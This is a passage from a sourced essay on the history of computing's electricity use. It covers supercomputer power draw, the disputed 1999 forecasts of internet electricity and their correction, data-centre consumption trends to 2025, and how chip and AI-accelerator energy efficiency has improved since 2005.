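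James Thornton, who designed the 6600 with Seymour Cray, explained in *Design of a Computer* (1970) why heat had become a problem. The machine's transistors switched in about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A signal took 1.3 nanoseconds to travel along each foot of wire between circuit modules, so a five-foot wire caused more delay than a transistor did. A fast computer therefore had to be compact. Engineers learned to pack parts together faster than they learned to reduce each part's power, so the heat per cubic foot rose.

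According to the computer designer Gordon Bell, the 6600 could make five times as many logical decisions per cubic foot as the CDC 1604, an earlier Control Data machine, and used half as much power for each. It therefore produced 2.5 times as much heat in the same space. Air could no longer remove that heat, so the 6600 had pipes of Freon, a refrigerant, running through the metal bars that held its circuits. The room's humidity also had to be controlled to keep water from condensing on the cold bars. Thornton noted that smaller computers did not need such dense packing.

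Cray left to start his own company, whose first product, the Cray-1 of 1976, drew 115 kilowatts. Disks and cooling brought the total to 250 kilowatts, according to The Register (2008). The average American home uses a little over one kilowatt, so 115 kilowatts is enough for about 100 homes, not the 10 or so given in the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. Cray Research's sales brochure *Cray 1S* gives the main cabinet's floor area as less than 70 square feet, so the cabinet drew about 17 times as much power per square foot as ENIAC.

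Dennard scaling did not help these machines much because they used bipolar transistors, a faster type that draws current even when it is not switching. During the 1990s, supercomputer builders switched to large numbers of MOS processors like those in ordinary computers. Each processor was efficient, but a customer with enough money could keep adding more. ASCI White, which IBM built for Livermore in 2000, had 8,192 of them. It drew 3 megawatts and needed another 3 for cooling, for a total of 6 megawatts, as much as 34 ENIACs.

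Today's largest scientific computers draw about ten times as much power as ASCI White did without its cooling. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Japan's Fugaku uses 1.7 TWh over seven years, an average of 28 megawatts. Fugaku falls short of exascale, a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) FLOP per second. Livermore's El Capitan passed that mark and took first place in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2024, drawing 29.6 megawatts.

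| Computer | Year | Power (kW) | FLOP per second | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 30 | 3 million | 100 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 115 | 250 million | 2,200 |
| ASCI White | 2000 | 3,000 | 12 trillion | 4 million |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 28,000 | 442 quadrillion | 16 billion |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 29,600 | 1.7 quintillion | 59 billion |

The speeds of the first three machines are peaks that real programs seldom reached, while those of the last two come from the Top500's standard test. This makes the older machines look somewhat better than they should.

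From the CDC 6600 to El Capitan, speed rose about 580 billion-fold, because efficiency rose nearly 600 million-fold and power use rose about 1,000-fold. Efficiency doubled about every two years, more slowly than in Koomey's sample. The most efficient supercomputers of recent years have improved more slowly still. Benhari and colleagues report a rise from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, a doubling about every 2.6 years.

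Benhari's team cites a projection that exascale computers would need as much as 100 megawatts, more than three times what El Capitan draws.

### A billion small computers

Manufacturers had built several thousand large computers by 1961. People were using about 23 million PCs in 1985 and about 1.2 billion in 2008, a doubling every four years, according to sales-based estimates that Koomey and colleagues collected.

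Since the power of a desktop hardly changed, the electricity PCs used should have grown roughly in line with their number. At 80 watts for a desktop and 30 for a laptop, all the PCs of 2008 running at full power at once would have drawn about 75 gigawatts, compared with about 2 gigawatts in 1985. The average was far lower in both years because most PCs were idle or switched off most of the time. Electricity use also grew somewhat more slowly than the number of PCs, because laptops were replacing desktops, flat screens used about a third as much power as cathode-ray tubes, and the US government's Energy Star programme had pushed manufacturers since the early 1990s to make idle computers use less.

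The computers that ordinary people use have shrunk, and so has the equipment needed for any fixed amount of computing. The largest machines have not shrunk since the mid-1960s, nor have all computers taken together. On Nordhaus's scale, a Dell desktop of the late 1990s was twice as fast as a Cray-1 and drew 86 watts, less than a thousandth of the Cray-1's power. Livermore could have replaced a Cray-1 with one of these desktops and saved nearly all the electricity, but it bought ASCI White because it wanted to run much larger calculations.

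## Predictions of runaway electricity use and the flat decade, 1999 to 2018

By the late 1990s, tens of millions of small computers were connected to the internet, and no one had a good estimate of how much electricity they and the network used. The last thorough US study of office equipment, from 1995, left out network hardware.

On 31 May 1999, Forbes magazine published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber, of the Manhattan Institute think tank, and Mark Mills, a consultant. They gave very high estimates of electricity use, putting the internet at 290 TWh a year, or 8% of the US total, and the whole digital economy at about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that within a decade "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the long argument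 it started with Lovins, an energy analyst.

Huber and Mills accepted that chips were becoming more efficient, but said that demand for computing was growing faster. This had been true of computers as a whole since ENIAC, so the argument was reasonable, but the numbers were wrong. The article said that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week and therefore used about 1,000 kWh a year, when the correct total from those figures is 624 kWh.

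Mills gave the full calculation in *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a report for the Greening Earth Society, where he was science adviser. The society was an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal-supply cooperative.

### The errors in the 1999 estimate

An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, or Berkeley Lab, to check the report. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through Mills's eight items one at a time. They mostly kept his method of multiplying the number of machines by their power and hours of use, but replaced the assumptions that conflicted with measurements.

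| Item | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 | A fifth as many servers, 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls, not 500 kW per exchange |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 0.2 kW each, not 1 |
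| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 0.2 kW each, not 1, and fewer hours |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kW each, not 1 |
| Routers in local and private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kW each, not 1 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, not 1,500 |
| **Total** | **295** | **36** | |

The corrected total was about 1% of US electricity instead of 8%.

The largest error was in the estimate for mainframes, the big computers that ran the busiest websites. Mills assumed each one drew 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 for cooling. One of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which Berkeley Lab had just installed, drew 150 kilowatts. Mills's own example of a modern mainframe, the IBM S/390, had a maximum rating of about 6.4 kilowatts. Koomey's team halved this to estimate the typical draw, multiplied by four to include disks and other attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling, which gave 19.2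 kilowatts.

Mills had counted the smaller web servers using an article that counted websites, treating each site as a separate server. One server can host dozens of sites, and the team assumed five per server.

Mills had a better defence of his figure for PCs. He argued that 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week used about as much electricity as 200 to 300 watts for 50 hours, and that many PCs were on for 50 hours or more. Koomey's team replied that people used PCs for much besides the internet, and that surveys put home internet use at between 2 and 12 hours a week. They disagreed partly about what counts as the internet, but that doesn't justify Mills's total. If all 81 million PCs had run for 50 hours a week at 200 watts, the team's total would have risen from 36 TWh to about 66 TWh, still less than a quarter of Mills's.

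Some of the corrections were also guesses, including the five sites per server and the fourfold allowance for disks. The team kept Mills's count of mainframes because it had nothing better, and called the result preliminary. A fuller Berkeley Lab inventory in 2000 estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of US electricity, compared with Mills's estimate of 13%.

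National statistics also showed no surge in electricity use. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, quotes the head of the government's Energy Information Administration, who told Congress that electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year since then, as internet use took off. Slower growth in other uses of electricity could have hidden the growth in computing, and Koomey accepted that it would take several more years of sales data to settle the question.

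By then investment banks and natural gas companies had repeated the 8% figure, as the journalist Robert Bryce reported in Interactive Week, and George W. Bush used it in a speech on energy during his 2000 presidential campaign. That year Huber and Mills wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a wireless Palm handheld computer needed as much electricity as a refrigerator once the network was included. Koomey writes in *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* that he and others published a refutation in 2004 with help from Palm.

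The forecast that computing would use half of US electricity was as wrong as the estimate that it already used 13%. *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011) gives total US electricity use as about 3,420 TWh in 2000 and 3,880 TWh in 2010. For computing to go from 13% of the 2000 total to half of the 2010 total, its use would have had to rise by about 1,500 TWh. Total use rose by only 460 TWh, so everything else, from lighting to steelmaking, would have had to use about a third less. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. That figure leaves out PCs and networks, but they would have had to use 24 times as much as data centres for computing to reach half.

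Huber and Mills correctly expected many more computers. They wrote that a billion PCs on the web would need as much power as the United States could then generate, around 800 gigawatts. Yet all 1.2 billion PCs of 2008 running at once would have drawn only about 75 gigawatts, not counting the network.

### The doubling of 2000 to 2005 and the EPA's report

Electricity use by data centres did then start to grow quickly. Koomey estimated in a 2011 study that it rose from 71 TWh in 2000 to 153 TWh in 2005 worldwide, and from 28 to 56 TWh in the United States. In *Worldwide electricity used in data centers*, he attributed three-quarters of the worldwide growth to greater numbers of "volume servers", the cheapest class.

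Congress asked the EPA for a study, and a team led by Berkeley Lab did most of the work. The *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2007) estimated that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, which was 1.5% of the country's electricity and more than its colour televisions used. Half of the data centres' electricity went to cooling and power equipment, giving a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 2.

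The EPA gave five scenarios for 2011. One simply continued the growth of 2000 to 2006. The one that people quoted most, "current efficiency trends", allowed for improvements already under way and reached more than 100 TWh. A Department of Energy fact sheet implies a more exact figure of 107. The other three scenarios assumed extra effort:

- Cheap changes in operation, such as removing unused servers and managing airflow better, would save 23 TWh and leave about 84.
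- The practices of the most efficient existing sites would save 60 TWh and leave about 47, less than in 2006.
- The best available technology would save 74 TWh and leave about 33.

The EPA's summary also gives the last two savings as up to 45% and 55%, which don't match its table. In the table, the last saving is 74 out of 107, or 69%, close to the 70% in the Department of Energy's fact sheet.

Koomey's 2011 study put actual US use in 2010 at between 67 and 86 TWh, whereas the server forecasts of 2007 had implied about 108 TWh. Actual use was near the EPA's scenario of low-cost operational changes, but Koomey found that the main reason was a smaller number of servers than expected. The market research firm IDC had forecast 15.4 million volume servers in the United States in 2010, and there were only about 11.5 million. The 2008 financial crisis had cut orders, and companies had started to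 run several programs on one server instead of buying a new server for each. The shortfall in electricity use was therefore due partly to efficiency efforts and partly to a recession unrelated to them.

Growth then slowed much further. The Berkeley Lab study quoted in Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* estimates that US data centers' electricity use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it reached 70 TWh.

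### Andrae and Edler's projections and a new count

Many forecasters still expected steep growth. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, of the telecoms company Huawei, projected the electricity use of communication technology to 2030, including data centres, networks and people's own devices. In their worst case it reached 51% of the world's electricity, again about half of the total.

*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) explains how such projections work. A bottom-up study counts the servers, disks and network devices in use and multiplies each count by the power each device draws. Few researchers do this because it takes a lot of data. Andrae and Edler instead scaled up an older bottom-up figure in line with internet traffic, and others have scaled by investment. Scaling in this way captures the growth in demand but allows too little for the growth in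 efficiency.

Internet traffic is a particularly bad guide to electricity use. It rose about elevenfold from 2010 to 2018, so if electricity use had risen in proportion, data centres would have used over 2,000 TWh in 2018. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, points out that the power a network device uses depends on the number and speed of its ports. Sending more data through the same ports takes hardly any more electricity.

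In February 2020 Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues published a new bottom-up count in *Science*, titled *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They found that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of only 6%. Some of the extrapolations, including Andrae and Edler's, had suggested that use might have doubled since 2010. The count also showed that some popular claims were impossible. One calculation of the carbon emissions from watching Netflix assumed that Netflix's data centres used 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times as much as all the data centres in the world.

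Andrae and Edler's worst case now seems very unlikely. Data centres, which were one part of their total, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in the mid-2020s.

The 6% figure overstates how certain we can be that electricity use stayed flat. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* describes a review of 258 published estimates, which found only two research groups with credible global models. For 2020, Masanet's group estimates 196 TWh and Ralph Hintemann's estimates 400 TWh. The estimate for 2010 has also changed. Koomey's 2011 study put world use that year at between 203 and 272 TWh, but the later figure is 194 TWh, which is below that range.

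### How much efficiency rose each year

The Science study measured computing in "compute instances", which are roughly virtual computers running on physical servers. From 2010 to 2018, the number of instances rose to 6.5 times its earlier level, while electricity use rose by 5.7%. Computing per kilowatt-hour therefore rose by a factor of 6.15 (6.5 ÷ 1.057), or about 25% a year, compounded. This means that electricity use per instance fell by 20% a year, and *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) gives the same figure.

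At that rate efficiency doubles about every three years, somewhat slower than the doubling every 2.6 years that Koomey and Samuel Naffziger gave in 2016 for computers at full load after 2000. But a typical instance, or virtual computer, could do much more arithmetic in 2018 than in 2010, so operations per kilowatt-hour probably grew more than instances per kilowatt-hour.

### Where the savings came from

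Koomey's summary also makes it possible to estimate where the gain came from. The number of servers rose by 30%, so each server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010. PUE fell by 25%. Together, the extra servers and lower PUE would have cut electricity use by about 2.5%. Electricity use rose by 6%, so the computing equipment must have used about 8% more electricity per server. Most of the improvement therefore came from running five times as many instances on each server for only slightly more electricity, and lower PUE contributed a further factor of 1.3.

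Better servers and virtualisation made that fivefold increase possible. Chips became faster and drew less power when lightly used. Virtualisation software divides one physical server into several virtual ones. Companies used to give each program its own server, which sat nearly idle most of the time while still drawing much of its full power. If a server draws 200 watts when idle and 300 when fully busy, five servers that are each 10% busy draw 1,050 watts in total. One server doing all the same work is 50% busy and draws 250 watts, which saves about three-quarters of the power without any improvement in the hardware.

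Disks improved even faster than servers. Electricity use per terabyte stored fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, but companies stored 26 times as much data, so storage used more than twice as much electricity in total.

The fall in PUE came largely from the move to very large, or "hyperscale", operators such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The 61 sites that reported to the EPA in 2010 had an average PUE of 1.92 and a maximum of 3.6, while some of the large operators' sites were already below 1.1. These companies pay for the large amounts of electricity they use and can design the servers, building and cooling together, whereas a bank or a university might keep a few hundred servers in a converted room. The large operators also keep their servers busier. According to the Berkeley Lab study of US data centres, nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale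 sites.

Several of these savings could happen only once, or nearly so:

- **PUE** cannot go below 1. Cutting it from 2 to 1.1 saves 45% of a site's electricity, but going from 1.1 to 1 would save only another 9%.
- **Virtualisation** can raise a server from 10% busy to 50%, five times the work. From there it can at most double.
- **Moving to a hyperscale site** saves electricity when a company moves its work there, and the company can't make the same move again.

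Servers, by contrast, can keep improving for as long as chip designers find ways to make each generation of chips better than the last.

Some of the one-off savings are still available. *Data center energy and AI in 2025* (Mytton, 2025) puts the average PUE at 2.5 in 2007 and 1.58 in 2023, with little change in the last few years. If 1.58 is representative and every site could reach 1.1, data centres would use 30% less electricity, enough to offset about three years of growth at 12% a year. AI offers less room for such savings, because companies have mostly put their AI chips in large, new data centres with a low PUE, and the chips are too expensive to leave idle.

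Masanet's team did not expect electricity use to stay flat indefinitely. They estimated in 2020 that known efficiency measures could keep it roughly constant through one more doubling of computing. At the 2010 to 2018 growth rate, that doubling would take three years and end in 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned in 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, might begin to grow faster than efficiency improved during the 2020s.

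### Growth since 2017

The IEA finds that data centre electricity use has grown by about 12% a year since 2017. Working backwards at that rate from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 gives about 220 TWh in 2018, reasonably close to the 205 TWh in Masanet's Science study.

The table joins the different estimates into one series. The methods are not the same, so the growth rates are only approximate.

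| Period | World data centre use (TWh) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 71 to 153 | 17% |
| 2005–2010 | 153 to 194 | 5% |
| 2010–2018 | 194 to 205 | 0.7% |
| 2018–2025 | 205 to 485 | 13% |

If we use Hintemann's 400 TWh for 2020 instead of Masanet's 196 TWh, electricity use would have grown only 4% a year from 2020 to 2025, and much of the recent increase would have happened during the supposedly flat decade.

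After 2018, demand for computing probably grew faster and efficiency probably improved more slowly, but the totals alone can't show how much each contributed. If computing per kilowatt-hour kept improving by 25% a year, the amount of computing must have grown about 42% a year to match the last row, up from 26% in the flat years. If computing kept growing at 26%, the yearly gain in efficiency must have fallen to about 12%.

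### Two readings of the episode

Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a report funded by the chipmaker NVIDIA, think the pattern could repeat. After data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, the industry focused on efficiency and growth slowed. In the early AI boom, companies bought every AI server they could get, and likewise began to care about efficiency when chips and power ran short. The report adds that demand forecasts can be too high because a developer often asks several utilities about the same planned data centre, and each may count it. In a sample of utilities and grid operators covering about three-quarters of US generation, projections made from 2009 onwards usually exceeded what the country later generated.

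In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) worries mainly about wasted money. He says that people in power believed the 1999 forecast, and that investors lost heavily on hundreds of unneeded power plants. He gives the forecast as half the nation's electricity by 2020, but Huber and Mills had said within a decade. The overbuilding was real, but electricity deregulation and cheap natural gas also encouraged it, so it's hard to say how much of the loss Huber and Mills's magazine article caused.

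The economist John Quiggin goes furthest in dismissing the worry about AI. In *The AI boom in electricity demand* (John Q, 2024), he calls it a "multiply recycled myth" and groups it with the Forbes article and the EPA's report. This is unfair to the EPA, whose report projected one near-doubling, not a doubling every five years as he says, and included two scenarios in which use fell. Quiggin also argues that even if the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent developing its model had all gone on electricity, the effect would have been "little more than a blip". At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, $7 billion buys 100 TWh, more than a quarter of what the world's data centres used in 2023. In November 2024 he thought the AI boom was probably already reaching a plateau, which was wrong.

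In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) attribute the flat years to conditions that no longer hold. Efficiency was improving quickly, and demand for each new service, such as search or streaming video, eventually levelled off because people have only so many hours in the day. They argue that large data centres now have little overhead left to cut, and that demand for AI models that reason step by step has no comparable limit, since more computing keeps improving the answers. The point about overhead is well supported, but the claim of unlimited demand is much more speculative, because someone has to pay for the extra computing and a slightly better answer may eventually not be worth the price.

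The 1999 case is the weakest precedent for doubting today's estimates. Mills was wrong by a factor of eight about electricity that people were already using, and power meter readings could have revealed much of the error at the time. The IEA and S&P estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of only 1.6. The projections of 2007 and 2015 are closer parallels, since the EPA, at least, had a sound figure for current use but overestimated future use.

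Forecasts of slow growth have also been wrong. A Berkeley Lab study published in 2016 projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, only slightly more than the 70 TWh they used in 2014. Data centres used 1.8% of US electricity in 2014 and, according to Lovins, 4.4% in 2023.

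## Chip efficiency since 2005, from processors to AI accelerators

Servers became more efficient through the flat decade partly because each generation of chips did more work per joule than the last. These gains had already slowed, though, because Dennard scaling ended around 2005, when chips' operating voltage almost stopped falling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If designers lower a chip's supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold to keep the chip's speed. But a transistor never turns off completely, because some electrons have enough heat energy to get across anyway, and more of them do so when the threshold is lower. At room temperature, this leakage grows by up to tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold. This 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size,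 so smaller transistors have the same problem.

The insulator under the gate leaked too. Dennard's rule required it to get thinner along with the transistor's other dimensions, and by the early 2000s it was little more than a nanometre thick, which is thin enough for electrons to tunnel through.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts leakage at about 0.01% of switching power for chips with one-micrometre features, and at roughly 10% for those with 100-nanometre features, which arrived in the early 2000s. (CMOS is the type of MOS circuit used in nearly all modern chips.) The paper also calculates that NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, would waste 520 watts before doing any work if each of its 80 billion transistors leaked ten billionths of an ampere, a commonly reported value. NVIDIA rates the whole chip at 700 watts, so the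 real leakage must be lower.

Leakage did not overtake switching power within the decade, although industry forecasts from the early 2000s had predicted that it would. In one 2014 study, it was less than 2% of a processor's energy use. Chipmakers had kept leakage down by changing the transistor's materials and shape and by no longer lowering its threshold voltage. Because the threshold stayed put, they could hardly lower the supply voltage either. The supply voltage had dropped from 5 volts to a little over 1 between about 1990 and 2004, and most chips still run at between 0.6 and 1.2 volts.

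As a result, each new generation of transistors improved much less on the last. At a fixed voltage, shrinking every dimension by a factor of 1.4 cuts the energy of one switch by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2.8 that Dennard's rule gives.

### Slower clocks and more cores

Clock speed was the first thing to stop improving rapidly. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz and carried out 60,000 instructions a second on half a watt (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012, *CPU DB*). By 2004 the Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times the 4004's clock speed. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips could reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. At a fixed voltage, power rises in proportion to clock speed, and a chip that already drew more than 100 watts could not draw much more.

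Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This can save energy because a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Two cores at half speed can together do the same work as one core at full speed. If the slower speed allows a 20% lower voltage, the two cores use 64% as much switching power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. This only works if the program can be split into parts that run at the same time, and many programs can't be. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in a language model, split very easily.

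LineShine, a Chinese system that TOP500 (2026) ranks as the world's fastest supercomputer, uses a processor with 304 cores that runs at only 1.55 gigahertz. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) gives the processor's rated speed as 60.3 trillion FLOP per second at 690 watts. At that speed, each core does 128 operations per clock cycle, and the chip does about 87 billion per joule.

Designers also turned to specialised chips. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions and move data, and comparatively little for arithmetic. A GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so it has less of this overhead per calculation, but the overhead is still large. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit to multiply two 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Perhaps a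 third of them serve that kind of arithmetic, which is still about ten times as many as the multiplier needs.

None of this fully replaced Dennard scaling for ordinary computers. Koomey and Naffziger's revised estimate is that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, or grew by 31% a year, compared with 54% a year at the older rate of doubling every 1.6 years. Ho and colleagues give a similar doubling time of 2.7 years.

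The public Processor Database, released by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 November 2026, makes these trends easier to check. It covers both ordinary processors (CPUs) and GPUs. Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, describes how he and Zachary Schmidt began collecting the CPU data about five years earlier, with money from a client at Sony PlayStation. The data run to 2025 and show that the number of transistors on a CPU has grown more slowly than a doubling every two years, though GPUs have done better. This is evidence about Moore's law and not directly about energy, but fewer new transistors also means fewer new cores and special circuits.

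### How fast AI chips have improved

Estimates of the annual gain in AI chips' energy efficiency range from 30% to 55%, depending mostly on which chips and number formats are sampled. The IEA gives 30 to 40%. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a 40% gain for leading GPUs and TPUs, a doubling every two years. Epoch's database holds more than 170 accelerators from several companies. For 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units, the two most efficient chips were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, and the H100, at up to 1.4 trillion.

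The highest estimate, from MIT, is that 16-bit operations per joule grew by 55% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025, and calculated the growth rate from the fastest one for each year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, the same doubling time that Koomey's team found for computers from 1946 to 2009.

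The match is partly a coincidence, because it depends on how speed is defined. NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speed for earlier chips. The trend therefore includes a switch to shorter numbers halfway through and the introduction of matrix units a year later. Both were real gains for anyone running AI, but the gain from switching from 32 to 16 bits can't be repeated.

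On the same company's chips, the doubling time for operations per joule varies widely with the number format. Across all 102 GPUs, it ranged from 1.4 years for 16-bit arithmetic that skips zeros to 5.2 years for 64-bit arithmetic on GPUs with few circuits for it.

Del Sozzo's team argues that Epoch's results are too low because its sample gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use, and because Epoch tracks matrix units separately from ordinary arithmetic. The two kinds of circuit compete for space on a chip, so a buyer gains when the designer swaps one for the other. This is a good reason to use the MIT figure for the past. A figure of 40% or less seems safer for projections, and the MIT team also doubts that GPUs can sustain their recent pace.

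Scientific computing that needs 64-bit numbers can't become more efficient by using shorter ones. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by 64-bit operations per joule on a standard test. Its leader reached 29.7 billion in June 2021, according to TOP500 (2021), 65.4 billion in November 2023, according to TOP500 (2023), and 72.7 billion in June 2024, according to TOP500 (2024). The top figure rose by less than 1% over the next two years. KAIROS, a small machine in Toulouse, led the list in June 2026 with 73.3 billion, according to TOP500 (2026).

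Both of those leaders use the same generation of NVIDIA chips. The company's newer GPUs are much faster at AI arithmetic, but NVIDIA has cut back their 64-bit circuits to make room for the AI circuits. The stall is therefore partly the result of a choice about what to build, and is weak evidence of what a new chip designed for 64-bit work could do.

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, reports much faster progress for whole racks. It aims to raise AI operations per joule 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, which would require an increase of 65% a year. AMD (2026) says it had reached an estimated fourfold gain by mid-2026, ahead of the threefold gain it had planned. AMD's estimate combines measurements with modelled figures for products without final performance data. To reach its goal, AMD needs another fivefold gain in about four years, or 50% a year.

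AMD also expects two of its racks in 2030 to do the work of 570 racks from 2024, using a twentieth of the electricity. This would save far more space than energy, because each new rack would have to draw about 14 times as much power as an old one.

### Where the gains came from

NVIDIA likes to cite "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, which is the claim that the company's chips became about 1,000 times faster at AI in eight years. The comparison runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations a second, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they are zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats in this way because the number of bits can't keep falling.

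The table divides the gain into rough factors, which multiply to about 1,050.

| Part of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More power per GPU | 4 | 300 watts, then about 1,200 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | Speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Works only if at least two numbers in every four are zero |
| Matrix units | 5 | NVIDIA's best GPU of 2017 compared with AMD's, which had none |
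| Smaller transistors and everything else | 6.6 | What is left over |

The first factor makes the chip faster but no more efficient. Without it, operations per joule rose about 260-fold. Shorter numbers and skipped zeros account for a factor of eight, and matrix units for a factor of five. The remaining factor of 6.6 in eight years is a doubling about every three years, close to the rate for ordinary computers since 2000. This remainder includes better circuit design, and it depends heavily on the factor of five, which is a guess from one pair of chips.

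Numbers with fewer bits take less energy to move and to multiply. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, compared with about 4,800 for a 16-bit one. In practice chips gain less than that, because multipliers are only a small part of the chip. From 4 bits, the length can be halved only twice more, and models may lose too much accuracy well before numbers reach a single bit.

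A matrix unit needs fewer instructions because each one triggers many calculations. The first version of NVIDIA's matrix unit, the Tensor Core, multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third, doing all 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one clock cycle. Later versions handle larger grids, so the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions is a smaller share of the energy used, and enlarging the grids further saves less.

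In real use, memory matters at least as much as arithmetic, but the peak speeds in these comparisons don't account for it. Ho's team estimates that one 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5. Fetching a single 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, as much energy as about 530 operations. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and mount them beside the processor to keep the wires short. Even so, the top GPUs' memory bandwidth per watt (bandwidth is the rate at which data can move in and out) grew by only 19% a year, compared with 55% for 16-bit arithmetic. This widening gap matters because an accelerator that has to wait for data can't reach its rated efficiency.

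### From ENIAC to a current accelerator

One addition on ENIAC used 34.8 joules. NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, is rated at 1,100 watts and can do 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes 0.24 picojoules (1,100 ÷ 4,500 trillion joules). The B300 therefore does about 142 trillion times as many operations per joule as ENIAC.

If efficiency had doubled every 1.6 years over the 79 years between the two machines, it would have risen by a factor of 2<sup>79/1.6</sup>, or about 730 trillion. If the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, the factor would have been about 11 trillion. The 8-bit result is one-fifth of the first figure and 13 times the second.

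It would be easy to conclude that AI chips have beaten the post-2000 trend, but the number format decides this.

| Machine and format | Picojoules per operation | Gain over ENIAC | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, 64-bit | 13.6 | 2.5 trillion | 1.92 years |
| B300, 16-bit | 0.49 | 71 trillion | 1.72 years |
| B300, 8-bit | 0.24 | 142 trillion | 1.68 years |
| B300, 4-bit | 0.08 | 443 trillion | 1.62 years |

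The 16-bit row assumes half the 8-bit speed, the usual ratio. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 170. ENIAC added ten-digit numbers, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so KAIROS is the fairest match for ENIAC's work. By that standard, efficiency is less than a quarter of the slower prediction, but with 4-bit numbers it is 39 times higher than that prediction.

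Besides the difference in format, KAIROS's figure comes from a test of a whole computer, whereas the B300's is the theoretical peak of one chip. GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If the B300's share is the same and it reaches 40% of its peak speed, a plausible value for well-run training, the 8-bit gain over ENIAC falls from 142 trillion to about 23 trillion. The estimate for a Gemini prompt was lower still, at four trillion, which is unsurprising for a service that keeps spare machines running and reads a lot from memory.

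Koomey's law is based on Nordhaus's scale, which rates ENIAC far below its speed at addition, so the law should overstate the gain in plain additions. This is probably part of the reason the gain falls short of the 1.6-year prediction.

### How much further chips can go

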